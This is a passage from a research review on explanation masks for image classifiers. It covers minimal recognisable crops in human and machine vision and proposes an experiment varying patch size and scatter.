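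*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varies only how correct an explanation is. People predict how a simulated classifier will label a curve, with a heatmap meant to mark the part that matters. The heatmap overlaps the true part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. The curves are time series rather than images, and the heatmap stays visible during prediction, but researchers could vary how scattered a mask's patches are in the same controlled way.

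### The smallest crops people recognise

Research on human vision gives some guidance on patch size. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, looked for the smallest parts of a photograph that people can still recognise. They recruited thousands of people online, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Less than Meets the Eye*. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes how the researchers cropped each image or lowered its resolution step by step until more than half of the participants failed to name the object.

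Recognition dropped sharply when a crop was made slightly smaller. If 90% of people recognise the smallest recognisable crop and only 20% recognise a slightly smaller version, the recognition gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for computer vision models on the same crops. But the crops came from a search for the point where people fail, and models may fail at other points. *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks* (Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix, 2019) describes many cases where a network classified one crop correctly and failed on another that differed by a single row or column of pixels. It reports that such drops are much more prominent in networks than in people.

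A mask patch below the critical size therefore shows nothing recognisable by itself, although several neighbouring patches together might. The grid's position matters too, since a patch border that cuts a narrow strip off an ear could make the ear unrecognisable. The experiments don't give one patch size that works everywhere, because recognition also depends on the object and the resolution. Someone designing a mask could crop a few of their own images in the same way and test the crops on colleagues. The results would apply to single connected crops, not to selections scattered over the image.

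A patch large enough for a person to recognise may be far larger than the classifier needs. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020) reports that the smallest patches a network could classify were usually unrecognisable to people, much like the sparse pixels that Carter and colleagues showed to their participants. The paper attributes this to the small number of classes. If a network only has to choose among ten kinds of object, a bit of feather may be enough to identify a bird. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* reports that networks classifying sketches gained little from combining information over areas larger than 47 × 47 pixels, about 4–5% of the image. Enlarging a patch until people recognise its contents can therefore add detail that the classifier never used, and readers may mistake that detail for the reason for the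 classification.

### Patch size and scatter remain untested

None of these studies varies patch size or scatter while keeping the classifier and the number of shown pixels fixed, and there seems to be no published study that does. It is plausible that compact masks help people understand a classifier, but this is supported only by researchers' own judgement and by comparisons in which other things also changed.

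Such a study would be fairly easy to run. On a 224 × 224 photograph, 20 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, 80 of 8 × 8, 320 of 4 × 4 and 5,120 single pixels all show 5,120 pixels, about 10% of the image. Each group of participants could study the same photographs and classifier answers with masks of one size, then predict the classifier's answers for new photographs without masks. For each size, another group would study masks with randomly placed patches or pixels, and one more group would receive no masks. The researchers would also need to check how often each kind of mask preserves the classifier's answer, because otherwise a group might do badly only because its masks showed weaker evidence.

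With 30 people per group, as in Colin and colleagues' experiments, these nine groups would need 270 participants. They put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50, so the whole study would cost roughly $450.
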